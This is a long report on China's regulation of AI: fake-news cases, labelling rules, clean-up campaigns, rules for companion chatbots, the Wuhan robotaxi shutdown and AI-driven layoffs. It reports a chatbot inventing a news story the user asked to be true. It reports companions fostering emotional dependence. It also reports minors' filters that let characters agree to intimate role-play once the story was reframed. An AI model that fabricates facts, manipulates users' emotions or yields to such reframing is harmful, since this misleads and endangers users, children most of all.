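In April 2023 a man surnamed Hong used ChatGPT to write a false story that a train in Gansu province had hit and killed nine workers. Hamilton (2023), in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*, reported that 21 accounts belonging to one media company quickly posted the story, and that it had 15,000 views by the time police realised it was false. Police searched Hong's home and took criminal coercive measures against him. Zhang (2023), in *Police in Gansu hold man they say spread fake news*, reported that he was suspected of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order crime, and that his motive was money. These early reports of his detention do not establish that a court convicted him.

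An audience of 15,000 views is very small by Chinese standards, but the case became famous because it was, as the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT* noted, the first known detention in China over the use of an AI chatbot. Hamilton described it as one of the first enforcement actions under China's new deepfake rules, but those rules set no penalties of their own, and the offence came from ordinary criminal law.

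The second rumour was an image of a small child in a fur hat, trapped under rubble, which moved many people on Chinese social media after an earthquake struck Dingri county in Tibet on 7 January 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Child Trapped Under Building Debris 'So Pitiful'* reported that it was AI-generated. Abrar's *Old and AI-generated images circulated following Tibet earthquake* found the image on Facebook too, alongside real photographs from disasters 14 and 16 years earlier, which misled people in much the same way without the use of AI.

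The consequences for the people responsible are less clear. OECD's *AI-generated images fuel earthquake misinformation* (2025), another machine-written summary, reports that accounts used such images to ask for donations and that police detained people. It doesn't specify any offence or sentence, or whether the person who made the child's picture was among those detained.

The 2026 case, from Shehong in Sichuan province, is much better documented. A woman surnamed Dong had joined online groups that swapped tips on earning money from AI writing. She asked Doubao, a chatbot made by the Chinese company ByteDance, for a recent news story about an act of courage. She specified that it be "true and based on verifiable evidence" and have an "extremely sensational" headline. Doubao invented a story about a supermarket employee who disarmed a drunk man with a knife. Dong posted it on Toutiao, ByteDance's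 news platform, where police found it on a routine patrol. They said it had caused panic, but did not say how many people had seen it. She received an administrative penalty and an order to delete all her false posts. Jiang reports that she had earned 15 yuan, or about two dollars, from nearly a year of similar posts.

This case is difficult because Article 29 covers people who spread rumours deliberately, and the police said that Dong believed what the chatbot told her. One can reasonably argue for punishing her anyway, because people should check a report of a knife attack before announcing it to a whole town. But this makes the user responsible for the chatbot's mistake, while Jiang reports no penalty for ByteDance, which both generated the story and hosted it.

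### From "deep synthesis" to labels

The deepfake rules are formally called the deep synthesis provisions (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定). The CAC, the industry ministry MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" covers much more than face-swapping, since it includes any algorithm that generates text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes.

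Article 6 bans using these tools to harm national security or the country's image, or to disturb economic and social order. It separately bans fake news. Companies must verify users' identities before letting them publish, and must screen both what users type and what the software produces. If someone uses a company's tool to spread false information, the company must correct it publicly and report it to the regulators. Companies must also conspicuously label output that could mislead the public, and nobody may remove that label.

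The provisions did not specify what a label should look like or what a video platform should do when one was missing. The labelling measures (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法), which the same three bodies and the broadcasting regulator issued in March 2025, covered both points from 1 September that year. The technical details are in standard GB 45438-2025, which is mandatory, unlike the standard for testing chatbots. Mandatory standards have no "/T" in their numbers.

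The CAC said in a Q&A published with the measures that they should establish which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. The last two details are more useful to an investigator than to a viewer, who mainly needs to know whether a video is real.

### One video from prompt to feed

Suppose a man in Wuhan wants a video of a flooded metro station. He downloads a video generator from an app store, which had to ask whether the app generates content and check its labelling documents before listing it. He signs up with his phone number, which links the account to a real person. The company that runs the app screens his request, but flood scenes have innocent uses, so the app makes the video.

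The company now has to add two labels. The visible one is a line of text in a corner or along an edge of the opening picture. It must include "AI" or the Chinese equivalent, plus a word for "generated" or "synthesised", and stay on screen for at least two seconds. The characters' height must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shorter side, which is 54 pixels for a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide. For sound recordings, the standard also accepts a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

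The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, information that a video player normally doesn't display. A field called "AIGC" holds the value 1, which means confirmed AI content, along with the company's name or code and a unique number for this video.

The man can ask for a copy without the visible label, perhaps because he is making a film. The company may agree if its user agreement makes him responsible for labelling the video later, and it must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. This exception covers only the visible label, so the file should still contain the metadata.

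Next he uploads the video to a short-video platform. The measures already require him to declare that it is AI-generated. In May 2026 the CAC also ordered platforms to make choosing a label a compulsory step before publication, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). The platform also has to check the file, and what it shows viewers depends on what it finds:

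| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the video as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In each of these situations, the platform adds its own name and a new number to the metadata. If the video causes a panic, investigators can see which app made it, ask the company which account matches the number, and find the man through his phone. But if he removes the metadata, crops the picture, doesn't declare that the video is AI-made and gets past the platform's detector, his flood video appears in the feed as a real one would.

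The measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws. They require companies to submit labelling documents when they register a service, so developers have to plan for labels before release.

### The clean-up campaigns

Most enforcement comes in campaigns, in which the CAC names a problem and platforms spend a few months removing content and accounts. The CAC ran "Clear and Bright" (清朗) campaigns against AI misuse in 2025 and 2026. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) gives results for the first phase of the 2025 campaign, and Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) covers both phases of the 2026 campaign. Smaller operations dealt with unlabelled content (TechNode, 2026) and fakes of celebrities (Xinhua, *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题*, 2026).

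| Operation | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, sites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse, first phase, April–June 2025 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 | over 3,500 |
| Unlabelled AI content, reported February 2026 | over 543,000 | 13,421 | none given |
| AI misuse, first phase, from April 2026 | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 |
| AI misuse, second phase, to 2 September 2026 | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 |
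| Fakes of public figures, reported November 2026 | over 47,000 | 3,961 | none given |

Between the first phases of 2025 and 2026, the number of items removed grew about sixfold and the number of accounts about sevenfold. These increases may reflect more AI content, more enforcement effort or both. In the first phase of 2026, regulators also had nine open-source datasets taken down, a small sign that enforcement reaches beyond finished apps.

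However, these totals cover more than rumours. The examples in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) include fake disaster and rescue scenes, but they begin with vulgar remakes of *Journey to the West* and other classics, and also include disturbing children's cartoons, face-swapped celebrities and software that runs social media accounts as if a person were behind them. The CAC doesn't publish how many of the 5.61 million items fell into each group, and the totals don't show how much the platforms missed.

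Judging by local figures, a few large platforms seem to account for much of the total. By late July, companies in Shanghai had removed 1.74 million posts in about a month, according to MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026). That is nearly a third of the national figure reported five weeks later.

### Whether the labels work

In March 2026, more than six months after the labelling measures took effect, the CAC acknowledged that inconsistent standards across platforms had let AI-generated content, staged marketing and invented stories go unlabelled, misleading the public and disrupting social order. Yang (2026), in *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, reported the statement, which came before choosing a label became compulsory for short videos. Twelve platforms tried that system first. China Daily reported that platforms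 must also review old videos in batches and correct their labels.

Labelling is incomplete elsewhere too. Indicator's *AI labels* lists a March 2026 audit of three generators and five social media platforms, which found multiple gaps in labelling.

Some of the weaknesses come from the technology itself. A screenshot of an AI picture doesn't keep the original's metadata, and anyone can cut a label from the start of a video in a few seconds. Text loses its metadata even more easily, because someone who copies a chatbot's story into a post, as Dong could have done, copies only the words. A digital watermark hidden in the picture might survive a screenshot, but the measures only encourage watermarks. The CAC explained that watermarks for multimedia and hidden labels for text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The standard reserves metadata fields where companies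 can store a digital signature, which would help to expose a forged label but can't restore a missing one.

Foreign tools are a bigger gap. ChatGPT wasn't officially available in China when Hong used it, so there was no reason for its output to carry a Chinese label. The same is true of output from an open-weight model on a private computer. In both cases the platform can rely only on the uploader's honesty and its own detector. Once viewers are used to labels on AI videos, they may also find an unlabelled fake more believable than before.

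Labels make enforcement easier. To punish someone for a rumour, police have to establish that an event didn't happen, but a missing label breaks the rules even if the content is harmless, so platforms can act on missing labels at scale. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) summarises one such operation. Labels probably also prevent honest confusion, as when someone shares an artist's picture without realising it is artificial. They are least likely to stop the people in the ministry's list, because a video of a collapsing bridge attracts few new followers if it is marked as fake. Comparing how many people believed AI rumours before and after September 2025 would test labelling much better than counting closed accounts.

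### When the rumour may be true

On 26 August 2026 a flood of mud and rock destroyed Gyirong port, a border crossing between Tibet and Nepal. CCTV News's *编造西藏吉隆泥石流虚假灾情信息，多人被处罚* (2026) lists ten people whom police punished for posts about the death toll, and does not mention AI in any of the cases. One man had written that thousands might be dead, but that he didn't know whether this was true and that officials had announced nothing. Another user, surnamed Zhang, wrote that more than a thousand people had clearly been swept away, and complained that officials were reporting 3 dead and 265 missing.

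Officials defend the penalties on the grounds that false figures frighten people and hinder rescue work. The police notice *网警依法查处2起涉吉隆泥石流网络谣言案件* (2026) accused a few users of chasing attention while ignoring the relief effort. The defence is partly persuasive, because families near a disaster need reliable information, most of the ten had no evidence for their numbers, and the law as written punishes only falsehood. Penalties can also be light. For example, a woman who had speculated about the cause of the disaster deleted her comment and signed a promise to behave.

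But on the first day of a disaster, nobody can reliably tell a good guess from a bad one, and the official count can be wrong too. Zheng (2026) reports in *How China buried Tibet flood images after Nepal disaster* that the official count of missing people had reached 558 by the morning after the flood, more than double the number Zhang had objected to. The increase makes it reasonable to have doubted the earlier count, though it doesn't prove Zhang's estimate right.

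Police also punished statements that were not factual claims about the disaster. Xinhua's *西藏网警公布6起涉吉隆泥石流灾害网络谣言典型案例* (2026) describes one person who compared the rescue unfavourably with one abroad, and another who said the government was using trivial trending topics to distract people. Article 29 can be applied to such statements because it also covers deliberately disturbing public order by "other means".

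Censors also removed accurate material. Zheng describes real footage of the flood smashing into the border gate. WeChat blocked it even in private messages, according to China Digital Times, a group that tracks Chinese censorship. An accurate hashtag about the port having reopened only half a year earlier, after a previous flood, got more than 347,000 views in under an hour before it disappeared. It led directly to questions about why the state had rebuilt in the same place.

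Something similar happened after the 2025 earthquake, when the picture of the trapped child gave officials good reason to warn about fakes. Authorities stopped updating the death toll within a day, according to Collective Study's *Questions Over Tibet Quake Casualties* (2025). The exile news site Phayul reported in *21 Tibetan netizens interrogated and punished for sharing updates on Dingri earthquake* that police had punished people for describing the situation. More than two weeks later, no international news organisation had been able to report directly from the area, according to International Campaign for Tibet's *Tibet Earthquake* (2025). Phayul and the campaign group both oppose Beijing's policies in Tibet, but their account fits Zheng's description of a region that foreign journalists can enter only on government tours. Without independent reporters there, the state both decides which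 reports are rumours and punishes people for spreading them.

Labelling could make this harder to challenge. Phone footage of a black wave engulfing a border post looks much like AI-generated video, and the measures require platforms to label anything that shows signs of AI as suspected AI content. They ban malicious forgery of labels, but a detector that flags real footage by mistake is not committing malicious forgery. The person who filmed it would have to convince the platform that the footage was real while the disaster was still news.

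## Companion chatbots and emotional dependence

Labels help people who might mistake AI for the real thing, but they do much less for users who know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached to it anyway. The CAC published draft rules for companion chatbots in December 2025. On 10 April 2026, it and four other bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued the final text as the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like Interactive AI Services* (2026) (人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法), which took effect on 15 July.

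By that date the largest platforms had decided to leave the business. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced they would close their custom characters on 15 July, and Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its own on 30 June. The companies called these characters "agents" (智能体), but the ones people missed were mostly used just for conversation. China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman whose boyfriend died in a car accident in late June. She made a character of him by cloning his voice and entering details of his personality and their memories. Four days after she finished, she learned that the service was closing and felt she had lost him again.

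Estimates of the market's size are rough. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) put the number of bereft users in the millions. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 60 percent had used AI and over 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI.

### Why a private attachment concerns the state

The CAC's stated reasons are mostly about protecting users. Beijing News's *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) quotes an official who listed harm to minors' health, threats to information security, danger to people's lives and worsening ethical problems. Officials and the experts in state media also warn of isolation, arguing that a companion that is always available and always agrees leaves children unprepared for people who don't. In People's Daily's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), a mother describes her son getting angry at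 another parent who had warned him away from the edge of some steps. She blames the AI for always taking his side. The survey can't be used to tell whether she was right, because children who are already lonely may be the ones who turn to AI.

Few of the cases behind the rules are Chinese. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) found that Chinese policy discussions often cited a teenager in Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.AI. They knew of no Chinese case as widely publicised. The known incidents in China mainly involve sexualised characters and children getting past age checks.

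Several American states also regulate companion chatbots, but for narrower reasons. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California, and argues that the American laws intervene only at extremes such as suicide and otherwise let users decide how close to get to a machine, while China treats the attachment itself as a risk to social relations and values. The final Chinese text supports this reading. It bans services that "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction", in the translation given by CNA's *'Like my lover'* (2026), and so damage users' real relationships. A company could therefore be in breach even if the user were happy with the service.

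The companion measures don't mention marriage or births, and they ban virtual partners only for minors. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some users suspect the government's real aim is for them to find human partners and have children. A state worried about births might well dislike AI boyfriends, but the measures let adults, whom such a state would want to see marry, keep them.

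The companies' power is a more plausible unstated worry. One user told China Newsweek that in April the "gentle sister" she had created turned cold and began refusing hugs. She guessed that the platform had changed something. A company that can alter a user's confidant could also have it recommend a product or a political opinion to everyone who uses it. Article 10 of the measures comes close to addressing this worry by forbidding companies to make controlling users' psychology an aim of the service. Article 8 forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, and its list of banned content starts with subversion and separatism, as such lists usually do.

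### What changed between the draft and the final text

The December 2025 draft was open for comment until 25 January 2026. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction; work, study and customer service tools without it are exempt |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
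| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18; other services need a parent's consent for under-14s |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban; companies must give guidance and warnings |
| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of it | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
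| Right to exit | Applies to "emotional companionship" services | Applies to every service covered |
| Serious risks | Restrict or cut off the user concerned and report to the authorities | Restrict or suspend a risky service; no duty to report |
| Penalties | Warnings and suspension | Also fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The regulators gave companies most of what they needed on data. Singer and Sheehan had thought the regulators would probably soften the consent clause, because nearly all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. But the rules on minors became stricter. The penalties did too, whereas those in the 2023 chatbot rules had not.

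Either keeping or dropping the ban on imitating older people's relatives could cause harm. A chatbot imitating a dead husband may comfort a widow, but it may also persuade her to hand over her savings. The final text drops the ban, encourages companionship for the elderly, and relies on warnings to deal with the danger.

Article 3 of the draft also mentioned preventing "abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控), a phrase missing from the final text. The drafters did not specify who would lose control. They probably meant that companies and regulators might fail to control these services, since nothing else in the draft concerns AI acting against its developer's instructions.

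### Inside a conversation

At registration, the company must ask for the user's age and for a guardian or emergency contact. It must make clear that the user is dealing with AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if it detects signs of excessive dependence. An adult who talks to a companion without a break should see a reminder about the time every two hours, but the reminders don't end the conversation. If the user types a keyword to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the character can't plead with them to stay.

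The limits on design are harder to apply. A company may not make dependence or the replacement of human contact an aim of its service, but the features that make a companion useful also make it easy to grow attached to. Another user told China Newsweek she was surprised and pleased when her companion suggested crayfish for lunch, a week after she had mentioned liking it. An inspector would struggle to prove that the company built this memory to make her dependent. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), the computer scientist Sang Jitao links the closures to the combination of long-term memory and an assigned character.

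Companies must provide a special mode for minors, with time limits and regular reminders of real life. Parents must be able to receive risk alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a company identifies a user as a minor, it must switch the account to this mode or take other prescribed measures, and offer a way to appeal.

Singer and Sheehan report that the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the draft's proposal for a human to take over the conversation, because a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text drops the human takeover but keeps the call to the user's guardian or emergency contact. That call has its own risks, since a girl whose distress comes from her father may be no safer once the company has phoned him.

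Both the draft and the final text require software to scan intimate conversations for signs of danger. The final text gives users somewhat more privacy. They can copy and delete their chat histories, and companies may not share conversations with third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise. More importantly, companies no longer have to report risky users to the authorities. Under the draft, a confession to a chatbot could have reached an official. But investigators can still use the exception for other laws to obtain conversations, and Article 13 requires companies to protect privacy while monitoring for danger without explaining how.

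### Which services need an assessment

A company must assess the security of its service and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office once the service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. This threshold differs from the older test of whether a service could mobilise people, which is poorly suited to private conversations.

One companion app in Beijing News's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) had more than 400,000 ratings in Apple's App Store. It seems almost certain that fewer than two in five of its registered users had left a rating, which would put it above one million registered users even without counting those on Android. At that size, its operator must report on its crisis detection, training data, users' ages and hours of use, and handling of complaints. The provincial office reviews such reports every year and can inspect a company that skipped the assessment.

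Launching a service or adding a new function also triggers an assessment, as under the 2018 rule, so even a companion start-up with fifty users needs one. The user thresholds therefore matter mostly for services that have grown since their last assessment or that existed before the rules.

### Vague terms and the cost of compliance

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the hardest problem is deciding when a company must intervene. She told Southern Metropolis Daily (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026) that no numerical standard defines "inducing addiction" or the point at which a user's emotions call for human help. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, write that the measures don't make clear which companies count as providers. They also say the measures sort vulnerable users too crudely, and would take mental state into account, since a depressed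 30-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful pensioner.

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft TC260's standards, proposed a test for the draft's term "emotional interaction". A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the AI recognises the user's emotions, it changes its answers as a result, and it speaks in a "structured empathetic style". By this test, an AI maths tutor that notices a pupil's frustration and slows down is interacting emotionally, even if its tone is dry. The final text would probably exempt the tutor because it now requires the interaction to be sustained, but it doesn't say for how long. The technical standard for the labelling rules was ready when those rules took effect, but on the day the companion measures took effect, a deputy head of China's electronics standards institute was still calling for supporting standards, in Economic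 Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

This uncertainty helps explain why the big platforms closed their characters altogether. Zhang Linghan said users had created so many that checking each one for companionship was impractical, so the companies blocked access to be safe. Tian Feng, who heads a private research institute, made a similar point about liability and expects small companion companies that cannot pass an assessment to disappear.

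Defenders of the rules accept that costs will rise. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, told Science and Technology Daily that the rules are guardrails, not brakes, and will mainly squeeze out low-quality and sexually suggestive products. That argument is fair for office and study tools but less convincing for companion chatbots, because the companies best able to pay for compliance were among the first to leave. ByteDance can drop its characters and still offer a chatbot, but a small company may have no other product.

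Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, raises a different objection: policymakers should support people who seek comfort from machines as well as restrict the machines. The experts in People's Daily mostly recommend AI lessons at school, which would do little for a grieving adult.

### Enforcement, and a pupil with four accounts

Enforcement began before the rules took effect. In May 2026, Southern Metropolis Daily reported sexualised characters and useless age checks on several apps. The cyberspace office of a Hangzhou district then had one of these apps, EchoMe, withdrawn from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service in May to make changes. On 20 July the national CAC named unsuitable AI characters and suggestive content among the targets of a campaign. The newspaper's July account of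 official actions included no fines.

The rules' protections for minors are the strictest on paper but the weakest in practice. On the eve of the rules, Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜* (2026) tested ten apps in minors' mode, and none fully blocked intimate role-play. Several characters at first refused to become a boyfriend or girlfriend, then agreed once the reporter wrote into the story that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. The filters evidently checked messages one at a time, although the rule concerns the relationship between the user and the character.

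A month later, Beijing News found that six of eight apps let users dismiss the prompt for minors' mode with one tap. The other two required a name and identity number but didn't check the user's face. Face scans would close that gap but would also link a person's most private conversations to their face.

The newspaper also interviewed a girl it calls Zhou Qi, who is in her last year of junior high school. She had used one companion app for nearly three years, for two or three hours a day during term and at least five during the holidays. When the app began to require real-name registration, she used the identity numbers of her father, mother and sister. She now has three adult accounts and one for minors, and her parents don't know. The law gives parents controls, but they work only on accounts the company knows belong to children.

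## Robotaxis, layoffs and unrest over jobs

People who lose their work to a machine often lose it at the same time and know which company to blame, whereas attachment to a chatbot is a private matter. Chinese officials faced an early case of such job loss in Wuhan, a city of more than 13 million people where Baidu, best known for its search engine, has its largest driverless taxi operation.

### The drivers' complaint

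Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go (萝卜快跑), received permission in 2022 to operate in Wuhan without safety drivers. Sixth Tone's *Baidu’s Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China* reported that by July 2024 a 10-kilometre ride could cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car. Taxi drivers petitioned the city's transport authority to limit the service. A local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe, complained in a letter that robotaxis were "taking jobs from the grass roots". Bangkok Post's *Baidu robotaxis draw complaints from human drivers* reported that four of the company's 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because of falling income.

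The dispute spread nationwide in early July, after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian who, Baidu said, had been jaywalking. Within days, people were arguing online about whether driverless cars were stealing drivers' livelihoods. Even a satisfied passenger told Fortune (2024) that governments would have to worry if every taxi driver lost their job.

The city had few robotaxis. Its transport bureau counted 400, while South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* reported 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars. According to local authorities, a robotaxi completed up to 20 rides a day and a ride-hailing driver averaged 13.2, so the whole fleet completed at most as many rides as about 600 ride-hailing drivers.

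But drivers were already short of work. The city had warned in May that it had too many ride-hailing drivers, a job many Chinese workers turn to when other jobs disappear. The country had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to a Reuters report in Astro Awani. Economists told Reuters that the threat to these last-resort jobs could lead the government to slow the rollout of robotaxis.

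The transport bureau first tried to reassure the public, telling Chinese media that the taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that online claims of 1,000 robotaxis were wrong. Then, in late 2024, regulators stopped approving new robotaxis for several months, resuming in early 2025. They did so to calm public sentiment, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The story doesn't attribute that motive to any official, and it also describes the freeze as a response to a Baidu-related incident, so safety may have played a part.

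### A hundred stalled cars

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads, including two ring roads, and several drivers rear-ended them. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the news site ifeng, attributes this to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. Each car then followed its "minimal risk" procedure and stopped where it was. This is dangerous when a whole fleet does it on main roads, though it may be sensible for one faulty car on a quiet street.

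The emergency buttons were little help. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police came. Another called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Police said nobody was hurt.

Baidu and the passengers had lost control of these cars, but each car was doing what it was programmed to do in an emergency. A draft mandatory national standard, submitted for approval in June, addresses this fault. It would require the car's own system to find a safe course of action if communications fail, without relying on remote staff.

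Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. Five months later, Baidu had still not disclosed the exact cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

The consequences soon spread beyond Wuhan. In April three agencies, including the industry ministry MIIT, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to carry out full safety reviews. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that regulators had also stopped issuing licences for cars that need no human to intervene, and that companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or enter new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story, but Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand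 Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) also described a pause.

The freeze began to lift after the industry-wide review finished in late June, when some cities gradually started issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide had kept their services running and added hundreds of cars over the year. On 25 May, during the freeze, Shenzhen passed the rules described in Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026). By early August, Apollo Go was back in three districts of Wuhan, mostly on suburban roads away from the crowded centre.

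Bloomberg reported that Beijing was weighing public resentment over AI-related job losses as well as safety. But the orders described in its report were meant to prevent another breakdown, and none concerned drivers' incomes.

### When a company replaces someone with AI

Workers with an employment contract have better protection than ride-hailing drivers because they can challenge a dismissal. A man surnamed Zhou worked for a technology company in Hangzhou until AI took over his job. When he refused a lower position, the company dismissed him, citing restructuring and a reduced need for staff, and offered him 311,695 yuan (about $46,000). Zhou asked for more and won at arbitration. The company took the case to a district court in August 2025 and later to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, and lost in both, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement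 case* (2026) and OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

The case depended on a clause of the Labour Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract, with severance and a month's notice or pay, if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The court found that the company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and that nothing had made it "impossible to continue the employment contract", in the translation given by Fortune (2026). The ruling implies that adopting AI is a business choice, unlike a flood that destroys a factory, so the company should bear the cost to its staff.

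Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a similar case that a Guangzhou court published in June 2026. A graphic designer surnamed Wei had worked at a technology company for over three years when AI took over his work. The company dismissed him, citing the same clause, and paid him 41,000 yuan ($6,000). The city's intermediate court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was illegal. Courts and arbitrators in several other cities have also sided with workers.

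Legal scholars welcomed the Hangzhou decision, but the cost to employers is modest. Ordinary severance is a month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. If Wei's 41,000 yuan was his full ordinary severance, the doubled sum would be 82,000 yuan. That is seven to eight months of his salary, so an employer that expects AI to do the whole job would save that much in wages within a year. The law also lets workers ask for their jobs back, but this helps little if the job no longer exists.

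The Hangzhou court released its decision as one of a set of "typical cases", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees*. Such cases guide other judges' reasoning but are not binding precedents.

### What the government has promised and what it requires

Central policy on AI and jobs developed over about fourteen months. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which promotes AI across the economy, also called for more training in AI skills and stronger assessment of employment risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. That October, the Party's Central Committee asked for better assessment of how new technology affects employment. But *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* reported that Ma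 Yide, an academic and member of the national legislature, was still proposing an assessment mechanism for AI at the legislature's 2026 session.

In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*). In June the State Council's employment plan for 2026–2030 ordered officials to monitor how AI creates and destroys jobs. The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs* called this monitoring a "political hedge" behind the country's investment in AI. In July the labour ministry and three other bodies called for faster work on a system to assess AI's effect on employment (Jiemian News, carried by Sina as *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系*, 2026).

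The most detailed text came on 16 October, when the State Council's General Office issued "Opinions" on making AI development employment-friendly. ifeng's *国务院办公厅发文* (2026) reprints them in full. Opinions of this kind are instructions to ministries and local governments, which are expected to follow them. They are not law, so a worker can't sue a company for ignoring them. The wording of individual clauses also varies a good deal in strength, as a comparison with the existing law on dismissal makes clear:

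| Measure | Who has to act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Double severance for unlawful dismissal | Employers | Law, which arbitrators and courts enforce |
| Employment risk assessment of AI projects that could cost many jobs, in fields with market-access controls | Officials reviewing the project | Instruction |
| The same assessment for other AI projects | Officials | Instruction, but only "in light of actual conditions" |
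| Caution over the scope, strength and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Ministries and local governments | Instruction, with no threshold or penalty |
| An "unemployment buffer period", with early notice and help in changing jobs | Companies | Encouragement only |
| Contingency plans for AI job losses, within the system for preventing mass unemployment | Governments | Instruction |

Robotaxis are presumably one of the fields with market-access controls, since companies need permits to run them. If Wuhan received an application for 1,000 more cars, officials would have to assess the effect on ride-hailing drivers before deciding, and arrange support for them if the project went ahead. At the 2024 rates, the cars could provide up to 20,000 rides a day, the work of about 1,500 drivers. The Opinions set no number of lost jobs at which the city must refuse, so its government could use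 the assessment to delay the cars if it was worried, or treat it as paperwork if it was ambitious.

Retraining is the usual promise to those who lose out. The government subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *聚焦稳就业保权益*, and planned a special drive on AI skills for 2026. But it was not planning a large expansion, since its overall target for 2026 was just over 10 million places, according to Huanqiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇*. The Opinions encourage graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed to join AI courses. They also tell universities to add AI subjects quickly, which will mostly help later students. A record 12.7 million people were due to graduate in 2026, as Matsenko reported in *China will use AI to employ a record 12.7 million graduates*.

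### How many jobs are at risk

Urban unemployment averaged 5.2 percent in 2025, but was much higher among young people. The National Bureau of Statistics put the rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, at 18.9 percent in August 2025, a month when new graduates raise the rate. This was the highest since the bureau began excluding students at the end of 2023. Earlier in 2023, it had stopped publishing youth unemployment for several months after the old measure reached a record 21.3 percent. These figures don't measure how much of the unemployment is due to AI.

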